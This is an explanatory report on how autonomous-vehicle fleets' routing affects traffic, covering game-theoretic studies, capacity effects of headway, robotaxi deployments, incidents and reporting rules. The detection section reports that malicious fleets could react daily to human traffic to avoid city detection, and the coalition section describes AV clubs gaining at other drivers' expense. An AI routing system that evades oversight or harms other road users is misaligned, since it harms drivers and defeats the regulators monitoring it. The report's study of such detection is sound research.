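Competition looks much less harmful if each operator minimises the total travel time of its own passengers. Wan (2012) proves in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games* that, on parallel roads, everyone then has a shorter travel time than at the user equilibrium. Human drivers save the most time, and a small fleet's passengers have a shorter average travel time than a large fleet's.

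If all cars at the river crossing are AVs, a single fleet achieves the optimal average travel time of 14.8 minutes. The average rises to 14.9 minutes with two equal fleets and 15.7 with ten, because each fleet considers only the delay to its own cars. As the fleets get smaller, the average approaches the user equilibrium of 16.4 minutes. Splitting the market equally between two companies would therefore add about six seconds to the average trip.

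Wan's result also explains why such a fleet might struggle to grow. When half of the 1,000 travellers use a fleet-selfish fleet, its passengers travel for an average of 16.2 minutes and human drivers for 15.0. A passenger with a discount factor above about 0.93 would be better off leaving the fleet.

### Can a few AVs gain at everyone else's expense?

Even at a user equilibrium, every member of a group of drivers might gain if they switched routes together. Game theorists call an equilibrium strong if no group can gain this way. The equilibrium on Braess's network with its extra link isn't strong, because all drivers would save nine minutes by avoiding the link together. Human drivers can hardly coordinate this, but connected AVs could.

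In Braess's case the whole group gains. Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski (2025), in *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong*, look for cases where a few AVs, which they call a club, gain while the others lose. Their example has ten AVs and five human drivers, who all take the shorter of two routes. This pattern is an equilibrium and has the lowest total travel time.

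The two routes meet at a traffic light with a 50-second cycle. The short route has green for 21 seconds and the longer one for 19. If at least two cars use the longer route, the light adapts, and the longer route gets 31 seconds and the short one 9. In the model, the change takes effect on a later day. A single car that switches doesn't trigger the change and loses time, but two cars do trigger it. The table follows five of the AVs, with times in seconds:

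| Cars on the longer route | AV 0 | AV 1 | AV 5 | AV 6 | AV 7 | Average of all ten AVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 58 | 59 | 59 | 51 | 48.3 |
| AVs 1, 5 and 6 | 77 | 52 | 52 | 57 | 59 | 56.6 |
| AVs 0, 1, 5 and 6 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 57 | 60 | 54.4 |
| The same four and one human driver | 54 | 57 | 52 | 56 | 60 | 59.9 |

AVs 1, 5 and 6 save between two and seven seconds each. AV 0 loses 50 seconds, exactly one cycle of the light, apparently because it just misses the shorter green. The average trip of all 15 vehicles gets about 30 per cent longer. AV 0 then reduces its loss by moving to the longer route as well, and later one human driver does the same. By then AV 1, one of the founders, is saving only one second.

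The adaptive light is essential. If the light never changes and cars leave each road in the order they entered, no club can form on an empty route. Its last driver would be at least as fast taking the route alone, and at equilibrium no driver can gain by switching alone. With the adaptive light, extra cars can make a road faster, a case Wan's theorem excludes.

Psarou and colleagues found clubs in 244 combinations of green times, trigger thresholds and traffic levels, so the example doesn't depend on a single lucky setting. But this is little evidence of how common clubs would be in a city. The group's leader also needs to know everyone's travel time under all 1,024 combinations of the ten AVs' routes. A large operator could simulate these overnight for one junction, but the number of combinations doubles with every additional AV.

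### Could a city detect a fleet from traffic counts?

If AVs drive like everyone else, a city that suspects coordinated routing may have only its traffic counts to go on. Jamróz and Kucharski (2025), in *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games*, study when these counts reveal how many fleet vehicles are on each route. The city needs to know a lot already:

- the total number of vehicles on every route that day
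- the size of the fleet
- the travel-time functions
- the fleet's goal, expressed as the weights w₁ on AV travel time and w₂ on human travel time

The theory also assumes that the operator predicts the day's human traffic exactly and chooses the best split for that day alone. Under these assumptions, Jamróz and Kucharski prove that if w₁ is greater than w₂, at most one distribution of fleet vehicles fits the counts. Fleet-selfish, malicious and disruptive fleets all meet this condition.

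The river crossing shows how it works. A fleet-selfish operator that uses both routes equalises its vehicles' own travel time plus the delay they cause to the rest of the fleet. With a fleet of F vehicles, the number on A follows from the day's travel times and the slopes of the two functions:

fleet vehicles on A = (t_B − t_A + F × t_B′) / (t_A′ + t_B′)

If the city counts 709 cars on A and 291 on B and knows that the fleet has 500 vehicles, the formula gives 208 fleet vehicles on A. The true number is 209, and the difference comes from rounding to whole cars.

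The method fails for system-minded and humans-first fleets. With 300 system-minded AVs, the human drivers might split 400–300 or 500–200 between the two routes. Either way, the operator distributes its AVs to make up the difference, and the city counts 597 vehicles on one route and 403 on the other. A city therefore couldn't use the counts to check how a fleet that promises to be system-minded distributes its vehicles.

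A larger limitation is that the city has to supply the fleet's goal and size as inputs. The counts of 709 and 291 also fit a fleet-selfish fleet of 250, with 127 vehicles on A, and a malicious fleet of 250, with all its vehicles on A. They even fit 1,000 human drivers and no fleet, if β, the spread of the drivers' tastes, is about 2.2 minutes. One day of counts therefore can't show that a fleet exists or what its goal is.

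Real street networks bring further problems:

- Routes that share roads blur the picture. Suppose every trip uses road a or b and then road c or d, with 100 cars on each of the four routes. A fleet-selfish fleet of 100 puts 50 vehicles on each road. They could all be on a–c and b–d, all on a–d and b–c, or spread over all four routes. The city can work out the fleet's share of each road but not the routes.
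- Roads that slow each other, as at a junction, can also make the answer ambiguous. In the study's example, this happens when a car delays drivers on the other road, on average, at least as much as those on its own.
- Counting errors matter more as the fleet's goal gets closer to system-minded, because the guaranteed limit on the resulting error grows as w₁ approaches w₂.

Jamróz and Kucharski leave open what happens with several fleets, although a competitive market would have them. They listed a second part, on identifying individual fleet vehicles, as in preparation, but it doesn't appear to have come out by December 2026.

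Many days of travel-time data would probably reveal more about an operator's strategy than a single day would. Travel times on an ordinary road cluster around one value, with a tail of bad days. If an operator chose at random between two routing patterns, the times would form two clusters, and a city could notice this without knowing the fleet's size. But Jamróz and Kucharski point out that a malicious operator can do as much harm or more by reacting each day to where the human drivers are. Traffic then swings over several days instead of jumping at random, and they suggest that operators may prefer this strategy to avoid detection.

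An observer could also run experiments to detect coalitions. *Deviate or Not* (2024) proves that an observer who can make n agents play specially designed congestion games, built on Braess's paradox, can identify their coalitions in log₂ n + 2 rounds, or about 12 rounds for 1,000 agents. A city can't redesign its streets for each pair of cars, but it could close a lane or change a traffic light and see which vehicles respond together. That would require tracking individual vehicles, which raises the privacy problem that traffic counts avoid.

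## How much of the effect comes from driving style and not from routing?

In most of the studies so far, AVs drive like the people around them and only their routes differ. Many published curves of capacity or delay against the automated share instead come from studies in which AVs follow the vehicle ahead more closely, and either choose routes as human drivers do or have no choice of route. Treating the gains on those curves as the effect of routing would greatly overstate what routing can do. *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State* (Mehr and Horowitz, 2019) cites an estimate that closely spaced AVs could triple the capacity of a road, whereas ideal routing at the river crossing saves about 10 per cent of travel time.

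### From headway to capacity

The headway is the time between the front of one vehicle and the front of the next as they pass the same point. Suppose N vehicles pass a point in a full lane and a fraction α of them are AVs. Together they need N × (α × h_AV + (1 − α) × h_human) seconds, where h_AV and h_human are the average headways of the two groups. Dividing N by this time gives the capacity of the lane in vehicles per second:

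capacity = 1 / (α × h_AV + (1 − α) × h_human)

If human drivers keep a headway of 2.0 seconds, a lane with no AVs carries 3,600/2.0 = 1,800 vehicles per hour. If a quarter of the vehicles are AVs with a headway of 1.2 seconds, the average headway is 1.8 seconds and the lane carries 2,000. The table gives lane capacity, in vehicles per hour, for other AV shares and for two less favourable kinds of AV.

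| Automated share (%) | AVs keep 1.2 s behind any vehicle | AVs keep 1.2 s only behind other AVs | AVs keep 2.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 10 | 1,875 | 1,807 | 1,765 |
| 25 | 2,000 | 1,846 | 1,714 |
| 50 | 2,250 | 2,000 | 1,636 |
| 75 | 2,571 | 2,323 | 1,565 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |

Even in the best case, raising the AV share from 0 to 25% adds 200 vehicles per hour of capacity, while raising it from 75 to 100% adds 429. At low AV shares, the average headway stays long because most vehicles still have human drivers, who keep longer headways.

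Gains start even more slowly if an AV can follow closely only behind another AV, for example because the two have to exchange data. *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani, 2018) shows that in a randomly ordered lane the share α in the formula then becomes α², the chance that a vehicle and the one ahead of it are both AVs. At a 10 per cent share, that is one vehicle in a hundred. If AVs rearranged themselves into groups, the gains would fall between the two cases.

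The last column describes cautious AVs. If they leave more room than people do, every additional AV lowers the capacity of the lane.

### How closely do AVs follow?

Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used recorded traffic from a Californian motorway to train a simulated AV to accelerate and brake. They then simulated a long line of vehicles behind one leader, with human drivers represented by the Intelligent Driver Model, and plotted the fundamental diagram, which shows traffic flow against the number of vehicles per kilometre. Flow rises as vehicles are added until it reaches the road's capacity, then falls as the road becomes congested.

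The next table compares their simulated capacities at intermediate AV shares with the simple formula's values. The formula's two headways come from their all-human and all-AV capacities.

| Automated share (%) | Simulated capacity (vehicles per hour) | Gain | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,596 | – | 1,596 |
| 25 | 1,609 | 0.8% | 1,624 |
| 50 | 1,614 | 1.1% | 1,654 |
| 75 | 1,632 | 2.3% | 1,684 |
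| 100 | 1,716 | 7.5% | 1,716 |

Seventy per cent of the gain comes from automating the last quarter of vehicles. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the remaining human drivers, whose uneven driving keeps the AVs from smoothing the flow. The small changes at low AV shares deserve little weight because they all come from a single lead vehicle's speed profile.

The assumed gap matters more than the share of AVs. In another test every vehicle was an AV, with a time gap of 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds between the rear of one vehicle and the front of the next. With 60 per cent of the AVs at 1 second, the lane carried 1,773 vehicles per hour. With 60 per cent at 2 seconds, it carried 1,508, fewer than the all-human lane carried.

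The driving style of real AVs seems to increase traffic flow in some conditions and reduce it in others. In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to more than ten million four-second stretches of recorded driving, which included AVs from several public data sets. AVs kept longer headways than human drivers at 36 km/h and shorter ones at 72 and 108 km/h, so a higher automated share reduced the simulated flow at the low speed and increased it at the two higher speeds. Once the simulated road was congested, traffic made up only of AVs had the lowest flow, so these AVs add capacity mostly on uncongested roads, where drivers need it least. Much of the high-speed AV data probably comes from motorways, so the type of road may explain part of the difference.

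Lyu and colleagues also vary the order of AVs and human drivers in the lane. Their clustering measure is 0 for a random order, positive when vehicles of the same kind tend to follow each other, and negative when the two kinds tend to alternate. In the first table's example, AVs shorten their following gap only behind other AVs. At a 50 per cent automated share, the lane then carries 1,800 vehicles per hour if AVs and human drivers strictly alternate, 2,000 in random order and 2,250 if all the AVs drive in one block. A curve that plots capacity against the automated share alone does not show this range.

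In the simulations with recorded driving behaviour, clustering generally raised the flow at the two higher speeds, but it also made traffic less stable. When a leader slows down and speeds up again, each follower can slightly amplify the change in speed. In lines of 100 vehicles at 36 km/h, with many AVs in clusters, the change at the back reached about 3.5 times that at the front in the worst 5 per cent of cases. An average increase of 1.3 per cent per vehicle is enough to produce this. At 72 km/h the ratio was about 1.4. Lanes with many clustered AVs could therefore have a higher peak flow and a steeper fall after it.

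Lyu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between published results to this dependence on behaviour. Studies that assume AVs cooperate and keep short gaps often report gains, while studies of commercial systems find that they keep cautious distances and react late. Lyu and colleagues model a single lane, without lane changes or junctions.

### From a lane to a street grid

*MIXSim* (Haris and Roncoli, 2026) applies the headway formula to a small town, modelling traffic as a flow rather than as individual cars. The model divides every street into 100-metre cells, counts the AVs and human drivers in each, and recalculates each cell's capacity every five seconds from the local mix. It does the same for each turning movement at a traffic light, so a queue with many AVs clears faster on green.

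Human drivers keep a time gap of 3.0 seconds, and AVs keep a gap of 0.9 seconds. At the model's speed of 30 km/h, a vehicle needs another 0.6 seconds to cover the five metres it occupies. The headways are therefore 3.6 and 1.5 seconds, and a lane carries 1,000 human-driven vehicles or 2,400 AVs per hour.

In the main test, 5,760 vehicles enter a 4×4 grid of signalised junctions within an hour. Almost half of them have a choice of routes, and the model sends them along the fastest one at the moment. This rule is the same for AVs and human drivers, so the two groups differ only in how they drive. The table gives the average time per vehicle in minutes, including any wait to enter the grid, for three AV time gaps and with traffic lights that respond to queues.

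| Automated share (%) | AV gap 0.9 s | AV gap 1.8 s | AV gap 3.6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| 25 | 16.6 | 18.9 | 23.6 |
| 50 | 11.4 | 15.8 | 25.2 |
| 75 | 6.6 | 12.8 | 26.8 |
| 100 | 4.4 | – | – |

The routing rule is the same across the columns. With the short gap, full automation cuts travel time by 80 per cent. With a gap slightly longer than the human one, the average trip takes 22 per cent longer when three quarters of vehicles are AVs.

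The gains also start at a lower share of AVs on the grid than on a single lane. When a quarter of vehicles are AVs, lane capacity rises by 17 per cent, but travel time falls by 25 per cent because the grid is badly overloaded and a little extra capacity removes a lot of queueing. The same share of AVs would change travel time little on quiet streets.

The 80 per cent also depends heavily on how slow the model's human drivers are. A common planning figure for a lane at a traffic light is about 1,900 vehicles per hour of green, nearly twice what those drivers manage. Quicker human drivers would leave the AVs less to improve. Haris and Roncoli describe their gaps as simulation settings, not recommendations, and say broader conclusions need tests with other networks and demand levels.

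### When extra capacity makes trips longer

Extra capacity also changes which route is fastest, and drivers change routes in response. Mehr and Horowitz study both effects together, with AVs that follow the car ahead more closely than human drivers do but, like them, take the fastest route.

If all trips have the same origin and destination, and AVs raise capacity by the same factor on every road, total travel time never rises as the share of AVs grows. In the proof, each AV counts as a fraction of a human-driven car. For example, an AV that needs a gap of 1.2 seconds where a human driver needs 2.0 counts as 0.6 of a car, so automation has the same effect on travel times as taking cars off the road.

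With several origins and destinations, even taking cars off the road can make matters worse, and so can AVs. Mehr and Horowitz give an example with three places, A, B and C. Reading the times as minutes, with q as the traffic on each road:

- The road from A to B takes q minutes, and 17 units of traffic need to go from A to B.
- The road from B to C also takes q minutes, and 90 units need to go from B to C.
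- A direct road from A to C takes 90 + q minutes. Another 20 units need to go from A to C, and they can take this road or go through B.

With human drivers only, one of the 20 units of traffic goes through B, and both routes from A to C take 109 minutes. If everyone travelling from A to B switches to AVs, which take up a quarter of the road space of human-driven cars, the road from A to B speeds up. Drivers bound for C then switch to the route through B until 5.25 units use it.

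| Trip | Units | Minutes before | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 17 | 18 | 9.5 |
| A to C | 20 | 109 | 104.75 |
| B to C | 90 | 91 | 95.25 |
| Total over all units | 127 | 10,676 | 10,829 |

Everyone who starts at A saves time. The 90 units of traffic that start at B have no AVs and no other road to take. They lose more time than the others save, so total travel time rises by 1.4 per cent. Mehr and Horowitz suggest that this could happen if AVs spread first in a wealthy neighbourhood.

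The total is lowest when nobody goes through B. That minimum was 10,589 before the AVs came and is 10,372 with them, so the AVs improved the best possible result by 2 per cent while the actual traffic got worse. *Pricing Traffic Networks with Mixed Vehicle Autonomy* (2019) describes this as a general pattern and proves that suitable road prices restore the optimum when AVs raise capacity by the same factor everywhere. In the example, a toll worth 16 minutes on the route through B would be enough. Without tolls, under the same condition and with straight-line travel-time functions, the total can exceed its level without AVs by at most a third.

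Uneven capacity gains can raise total travel time even with a single origin and destination. Mehr and Horowitz take a network like Braess's, where an extra link can slow everyone down, and assume that AVs raise the capacity of the four outer roads by about a tenth and that of the link by much more. Total travel time is then higher with AVs only than with human drivers only. However, the totals they report for this network are consistent with a fiftyfold rise in the link's capacity. If the link's capacity only doubles, full automation leaves total travel time almost unchanged, despite the extra capacity.

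In mixed traffic, travel time also depends on which vehicles are on a road, not only how many. In an example from Lazar and colleagues' 2018 paper, one road always takes an hour. The other takes 10 × x hours when x units of human drivers use it, and AVs don't slow it at all. One unit of AVs and a tenth of a unit of human drivers want to cross. If everybody picks the fastest road, they all end up on the second one and travel for an hour. If the human drivers took the first road, they would still need an hour, but the AVs would need no time, and total travel time would fall to one eleventh of what it was.

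Making the second road still more sensitive to human drivers can raise the ratio without limit, so the price of anarchy has no upper bound in mixed traffic. For straight-line functions, Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani (2017) prove in *The Price of Anarchy for Transportation Networks with Mixed Autonomy* that the price of anarchy is at most 4/(4 − k) when a human-driven car takes up at most k times as much capacity as an AV and k is below 4. This bound is 4/3 when AVs drive like people (k = 1) and 2 when they need half the headway (k = 2). The potential gain from routing AVs well grows as their driving differs more from that of people.

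### How to read a curve

The river crossing shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that all 1,000 vehicles are AVs and that closer following adds 25 per cent to the capacity of both routes. The average trip in minutes is then:

| | Every vehicle takes the fastest route | System optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Human headways | 16.4 | 14.8 |
| 25 per cent more capacity | 15.2 | 12.7 |

Closer following alone saves 1.2 minutes and better routing alone saves 1.6, but together they save 3.7. When every vehicle takes the fastest route, the extra capacity from closer following draws more traffic onto the short route A, which wastes much of the gain. Because the two effects interact, a single curve that combines them can't be split into a part for each.

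What a curve against the automated share measures therefore depends on what changed in the model when an AV replaced a human driver. If only the headway changed, as in MIXSim, the curve measures driving style, and its accuracy depends on the assumed gap. If only the choice of route changed, as at the river crossing in the earlier sections, it measures routing. If both changed, the effect of routing is only the difference from a run in which the AVs keep their short gaps but each takes its own fastest route, as in the tests of the Los Angeles planner.

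## What do today's deployments show, and what would a city need to know?

Robotaxis, AVs that carry paying passengers without a driver, now operate in dozens of cities. They make up roughly half a per cent of traffic in Austin and perhaps 2 per cent in San Francisco, too little for their route choices to change travel times noticeably. So far they have affected traffic mainly by driving empty and by stopping in the road. If fleets keep growing as planned, their route choices could start to affect travel times within a few years, and most cities don't have the data to detect the change.

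### Fleets in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest US operator of autonomous vehicles. It had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its target for the end of 2026 is 8,000 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

In China, Pony.ai reported 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September in its quarterly results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Its rival WeRide had more than 1,800 at the end of July, according to *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026), an article on the business site 虎嗅网.

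Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles on the Texas register in November, compared with Waymo's 1,321. The technology site IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) notes that a registered car may not be carrying passengers yet. Tesla, Waymo and two other companies together have roughly 10,000 vehicles.

杨 (2026) reports in *百度Q3财报* that Baidu's Apollo Go is in 30 cities and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter. That is 1.6 million miles a week, compared with Waymo's average of 3.9 million a week in the second quarter.

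The 2025 position paper by Psarou and colleagues cites very different forecasts for 2030, one of a few million commercial AVs for ride services and another of 126,000 AVs in total.

Operators say much less about how their cars choose routes than about how many cars they have. Pony.ai says it uses reinforcement learning in simulation to teach its driving software to handle rare traffic situations. This does not support the assumption, common in the simulation studies, that fleets will learn their routes by trial and error.

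### What share of traffic is that?

Austin is a good place for an estimate because two fleets there publish their mileage. Tesla's driverless cars covered 438,000 miles in the week to 18 October, and Waymo's averaged 406,000 miles a week from April to June (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Together that is 844,000 miles a week, or about 121,000 a day, but the figures cover different dates and Tesla's is from its best week.

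If Austin's roughly one million residents match the US average of about 26 vehicle-miles per person per day, the city has about 26 million vehicle-miles of traffic a day, and the automated share is 0.5 per cent. If the two fleets worked only in areas with half of that traffic, their share there would be about 1 per cent.

San Francisco takes more steps:

1. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, as Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data. That is about 362,000 miles a day.
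2. Its fleet was over 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and over 900 in Los Angeles, according to the breakdown in Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. If all cars drive equally far, the San Francisco fleet accounts for 57 per cent of the miles, or about 207,000 a day.
3. A 2017 study of ride-hailing by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) implies a total of about 9 million vehicle-miles a day in the city.

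The share is 2.3 per cent if all those miles are driven inside the city. The real share should be lower, because Waymo's service area there is about seven times the size of San Francisco.

Theory and simulation mostly find effects at much higher shares than these. On the river crossing, AVs have no effect below 24.5 per cent if drivers care only about time. Learning AVs began to disturb traffic on the two-route network at about 14 per cent. The URB and Ingolstadt experiments use an AV share of 40 per cent.

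When drivers have personal tastes, there is no threshold, but the effect of a few AVs is very small. If selfish AVs replace 20 of the 1,000 drivers at the river crossing, they all take route A. The remaining drivers' average trip of 15 minutes gets 3 seconds longer, which nobody would notice.

Growth could change this fairly soon. If Waymo's San Francisco fleet also grew fivefold by the end of 2027, the same generous estimate would put its share at about 10 per cent, and at that share the selfish fleet delays each human driver by 14 seconds. But much of the growth will probably go to new cities, since Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on the same day in September.

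### Empty miles

The simulations replace a commuter's car with an AV that makes the same trip. Real robotaxis also drive to the next passenger, to a charger or to a busier neighbourhood. *Only 54% of miles traveled by Waymos in California have a passenger* takes its title from its main finding, based on 86 million miles and about 14 million trips from August 2023 to December 2025.

Hubbard reports that the share of Waymo's California miles driven with no rider aboard rose again in 2026, from 41.1 per cent in the second quarter to 47.9 per cent in the third. Rides fell by 3 per cent while miles rose by 18 per cent. The cause isn't clear from the data, but Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been moving into new areas, or that a pause in freeway service may have left the cars badly spread out.

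If 47.9 per cent of robotaxi miles are empty, robotaxis drive 0.92 empty miles for each mile with a passenger. Suppose again that 20 of the 1,000 drivers at the river crossing switch to robotaxis, and that the empty driving adds 18 cars to the two routes in the same rush hour. The extra cars alone lengthen the average trip by 13 seconds, over four times the effect of selfish routing. For now, a city worried about travel times should care more about where robotaxis go between rides than about which routes they take with passengers.

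How much traffic robotaxis add depends on how their passengers travelled before. Human ride-hailing drivers also cover more than 40 per cent of their miles without a passenger. Someone who switches from Uber to Waymo therefore adds little traffic, while someone who switches from a bus adds a lot. According to a report quoted by Streetsblog NYC (2026), ride-hailing caused about half of the growth in San Francisco's congestion between 2010 and 2016, and AV services may add to congestion in a similar way. The San Francisco estimate is the closest thing to a measured congestion effect, and it comes from cars with human drivers.

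Operators could also use empty cars for system-minded routing, a possibility the simulations don't include. It is hard to get people to accept such routing because somebody has to take the slow route, but an empty car has no passenger to delay. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 vehicles are AVs, that 48 of them are empty, and that the operator sends only the empty ones over route B. Everyone else's average trip gets 14 seconds shorter, and the operator sends no passenger on a slower route. This works only for cars with no ride assigned, since a car on its way to a pick-up has somebody waiting for it. The operator would also use more energy and lose working time on the longer drive.

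### When a whole fleet stops or leaves a road

On the evening of 31 March 2026, between 80 and 100 Apollo Go cars stopped on the ring roads and other main roads of Wuhan. They caused serious jams and several rear-end crashes, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, according to 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). It attributes the failure to a lost connection with Baidu's servers, which made the cars stop where they were, as their safety rules prescribe. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu lists at least 100 vehicles and no reported injuries.

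Baidu itself had not explained the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Service stopped across the city the day after the incident and began to return only in August, in outlying districts. China also suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months and resumed them in July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026).

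San Francisco had a similar problem in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars couldn't operate and caused jams, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Autonomous car use in California surges 500% since 2024* (2026).

Waymo's part in San Francisco's traffic chaos on 4 July 2026 is less clear. Uber wrote to the city that stopped Waymo cars had caused key obstructions, but *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) also lists the number of cars that came for the fireworks as a cause. Uber competes with Waymo in the city, so its letter isn't neutral evidence.

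None of these incidents was caused by route choice, yet they can delay traffic far more than bad routing. If a stopped car blocks one of route A's two lanes and halves its capacity, the formula gives a trip time there of 41 minutes instead of 14 until drivers move to the other route. Human-driven cars also break down, but not a hundred of them in the same minute.

One case does concern routes. Waymo took its cars off Bay Area freeways in May 2026 after some had driven into construction zones, and let them return at the end of July after a software update (Barmann 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). For more than two months, Waymo trips that would have used a freeway took ordinary streets or didn't happen. Hubbard found that weekly rides in California were about 9 per cent lower in July and August than in June, and that the dip coincided with the pause,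 though those months may simply have been quiet.

At an AV share of 2 per cent, such a decision hardly affects other traffic, but at 20 per cent it would. Suppose 200 AVs at the river crossing had been using both routes in the same proportion as human drivers, and their operator barred them from A overnight. About 134 cars would move to B. The next morning, human drivers on A would arrive more than 3 minutes sooner, and those on B would take 2.5 minutes longer. A safety team could cause this by barring AVs from one type of road, even without a learning algorithm or a selfish goal.

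### What navigation apps have already done

Navigation apps have been choosing routes for human drivers for well over a decade. They usually recommend the fastest route at that moment, which is selfish routing, though drivers can ignore the advice. This makes them the nearest precedent for a high share of automated route choice.

The best-documented effect of navigation apps is on side streets. In January 2018, the borough of Leonia in New Jersey closed about 60 streets to non-residents in rush hours, because apps were sending drivers through them on the way to the George Washington Bridge. The drivers presumably saved time, but residents were exposed to noise and danger, which total travel time doesn't measure.

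Evidence on total travel time comes mostly from models. In 2016 Jérôme Thai and colleagues modelled Los Angeles with two groups of drivers, one of which used an app and knew about small roads that the others ignored. As the app users' share grew, the average trip got shorter, but traffic increased in the towns beside the freeways. Thai and colleagues argued that the same would hold for AVs that follow the shortest path.

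Researchers at Google estimated in 2021, using a traffic simulation of Salt Lake City, that Google Maps cut its users' travel time by 6.5 per cent on average, and by 19.3 per cent for those it moved to a different route. These estimates come from the company that makes the app, and they don't show how it affected everyone else.

These results fit the theory reasonably well. The simulations probably overstate what selfish AVs could gain in places where many people already follow a navigation app, because the simulated human drivers don't have one.

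Cities may find it easier to keep AVs off residential streets than to keep off drivers who use navigation apps. Leonia had to threaten thousands of drivers with fines, while a city would need to persuade only a few robotaxi operators to change their maps.

### From a simulated town to real streets

Simulated AVs learn by repeating one trip, which a robotaxi fleet can't do because each ride can start and end somewhere different. But a real fleet collects travel times much faster. In September, Waymo completed about 51,000 rides a day in California with some 2,100 cars, or 24 rides per car. The long training times in the simulations are therefore weak evidence of how fast an operator could learn, and the success of a simulated AV that knows one trip very well is weak evidence of how good an operator's routes would be.

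Real vehicles can also change route during a trip, which RouteRL doesn't allow. Rerouting could make traffic steadier, because cars can avoid a queue as it forms. It could also speed up the swings between roads, which might then happen within one rush hour instead of over several days.

Cities will have to deal with more than one operator, as Austin already does. Tesla and Waymo drive about the same distance there each week, and neither has an obvious reason to tell the other where its cars are going. The finding that two fleets do little more harm than one depends on traffic having settled into a stable pattern, so it offers little reassurance here.

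The last difference is size. The learning experiments have up to about 1,200 vehicles, some 400 of them AVs, while Waymo alone has five times as many AVs in California, among millions of other cars. Psarou and colleagues note that one trip on a real network can have up to 10⁴⁰ feasible routes. A shortest-path algorithm finds the fastest one without listing the rest, but when a study gives each vehicle only four routes, that choice determines in advance which side streets can fill up.

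### What do operators have to report?

California has some of the most detailed public data. Its Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the passenger services, publishes quarterly figures on rides, miles with and without passengers, collisions, and stops in which remote staff help a car. Waymo reported 161,824 such stops in the third quarter of 2026, about four for every hundred rides. The number of trips in each census tract, a small statistical area, is redacted, so the public knows how far the cars drove in the state but not which neighbourhoods or streets they used.

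Other US rules leave larger gaps. Federal regulators require crash reports. California's motor vehicle department collected mileage from test drives, but as of 2025 operators didn't have to report commercial mileage, according to SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025). The Texas register lists vehicles but not where they operate. A bill before Congress, the AV Safety Data Act, would make companies publish their driverless miles and incidents such as unplanned stops or blocked emergency vehicles, SFCTA reports. That would help with cases like the one in Wuhan but reveal little about route choice.

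SFCTA's framework proposes that AV companies earn permits in phases, each with more vehicles or fewer restrictions than the last. Its sample reports track monthly mileage, injuries, vehicles that staff had to retrieve, and unplanned stops longer than 2 minutes and longer than 15 minutes. A city would need the same phased approach to study routing, so that it could compare travel times before and after each increase in vehicles.

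Rules elsewhere also concentrate on safety. The EU's 2022 type-approval rules for automated driving systems require manufacturers to report safety-relevant events. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government demand information from the companies responsible for self-driving vehicles, mainly to judge how safely the vehicles drive.

China goes further on paper, with 2023 trial guidelines from its transport ministry that call for operators to send each vehicle's status, including position and speed, to the local transport authority. The position data would be enough to reconstruct routes, though the guidelines exist for safety and accident investigation. 数智研究社 reports that a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in draft in June 2026, also requires cars to handle a lost connection by themselves.

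### Should cities assess routing algorithms?

In their 2026 position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, Psarou and colleagues argue that city authorities should work with machine-learning researchers to monitor and critically evaluate the routing algorithms that car companies propose. They want routing that is fair and keeps the whole network at least as fast as before. The 2025 version of the paper asked mainly for work by researchers, including shared benchmarks, more realistic simulators and careful deployment. The new version gives cities a role because neither simulation nor training on real streets looks safe enough.

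A city can learn a lot about how companies route their cars without seeing their code, which a company could seriously object to sharing because it is a trade secret. The city could send every operator the same few hundred made-up trip requests at the same minute each week and record the routes they propose. This would show whether the operators all choose the same side street, or whether one company avoids freeways. The test would work less well for an operator that adjusts each route to where the rest of its fleet is, because made-up trips don't put any cars on the road.

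Counts of each fleet's vehicles by road and hour would show where and when the fleets actually drove, and would make coordinated fleets much easier to detect than total traffic counts do. Operators may resist sharing this data because a rival could use it to find profitable neighbourhoods. A city could keep the counts confidential or publish them after a delay.

Passengers' privacy is harder to protect. A list of individual trips can reveal where a person lives, works and sees a doctor, even without a name attached. Hourly totals per road reveal much less, especially if the city leaves out roads with only a few cars. Nearly half of Waymo's miles are driven with nobody aboard, and Waymo could report those routes in more detail as long as it left out pickup and drop-off locations.

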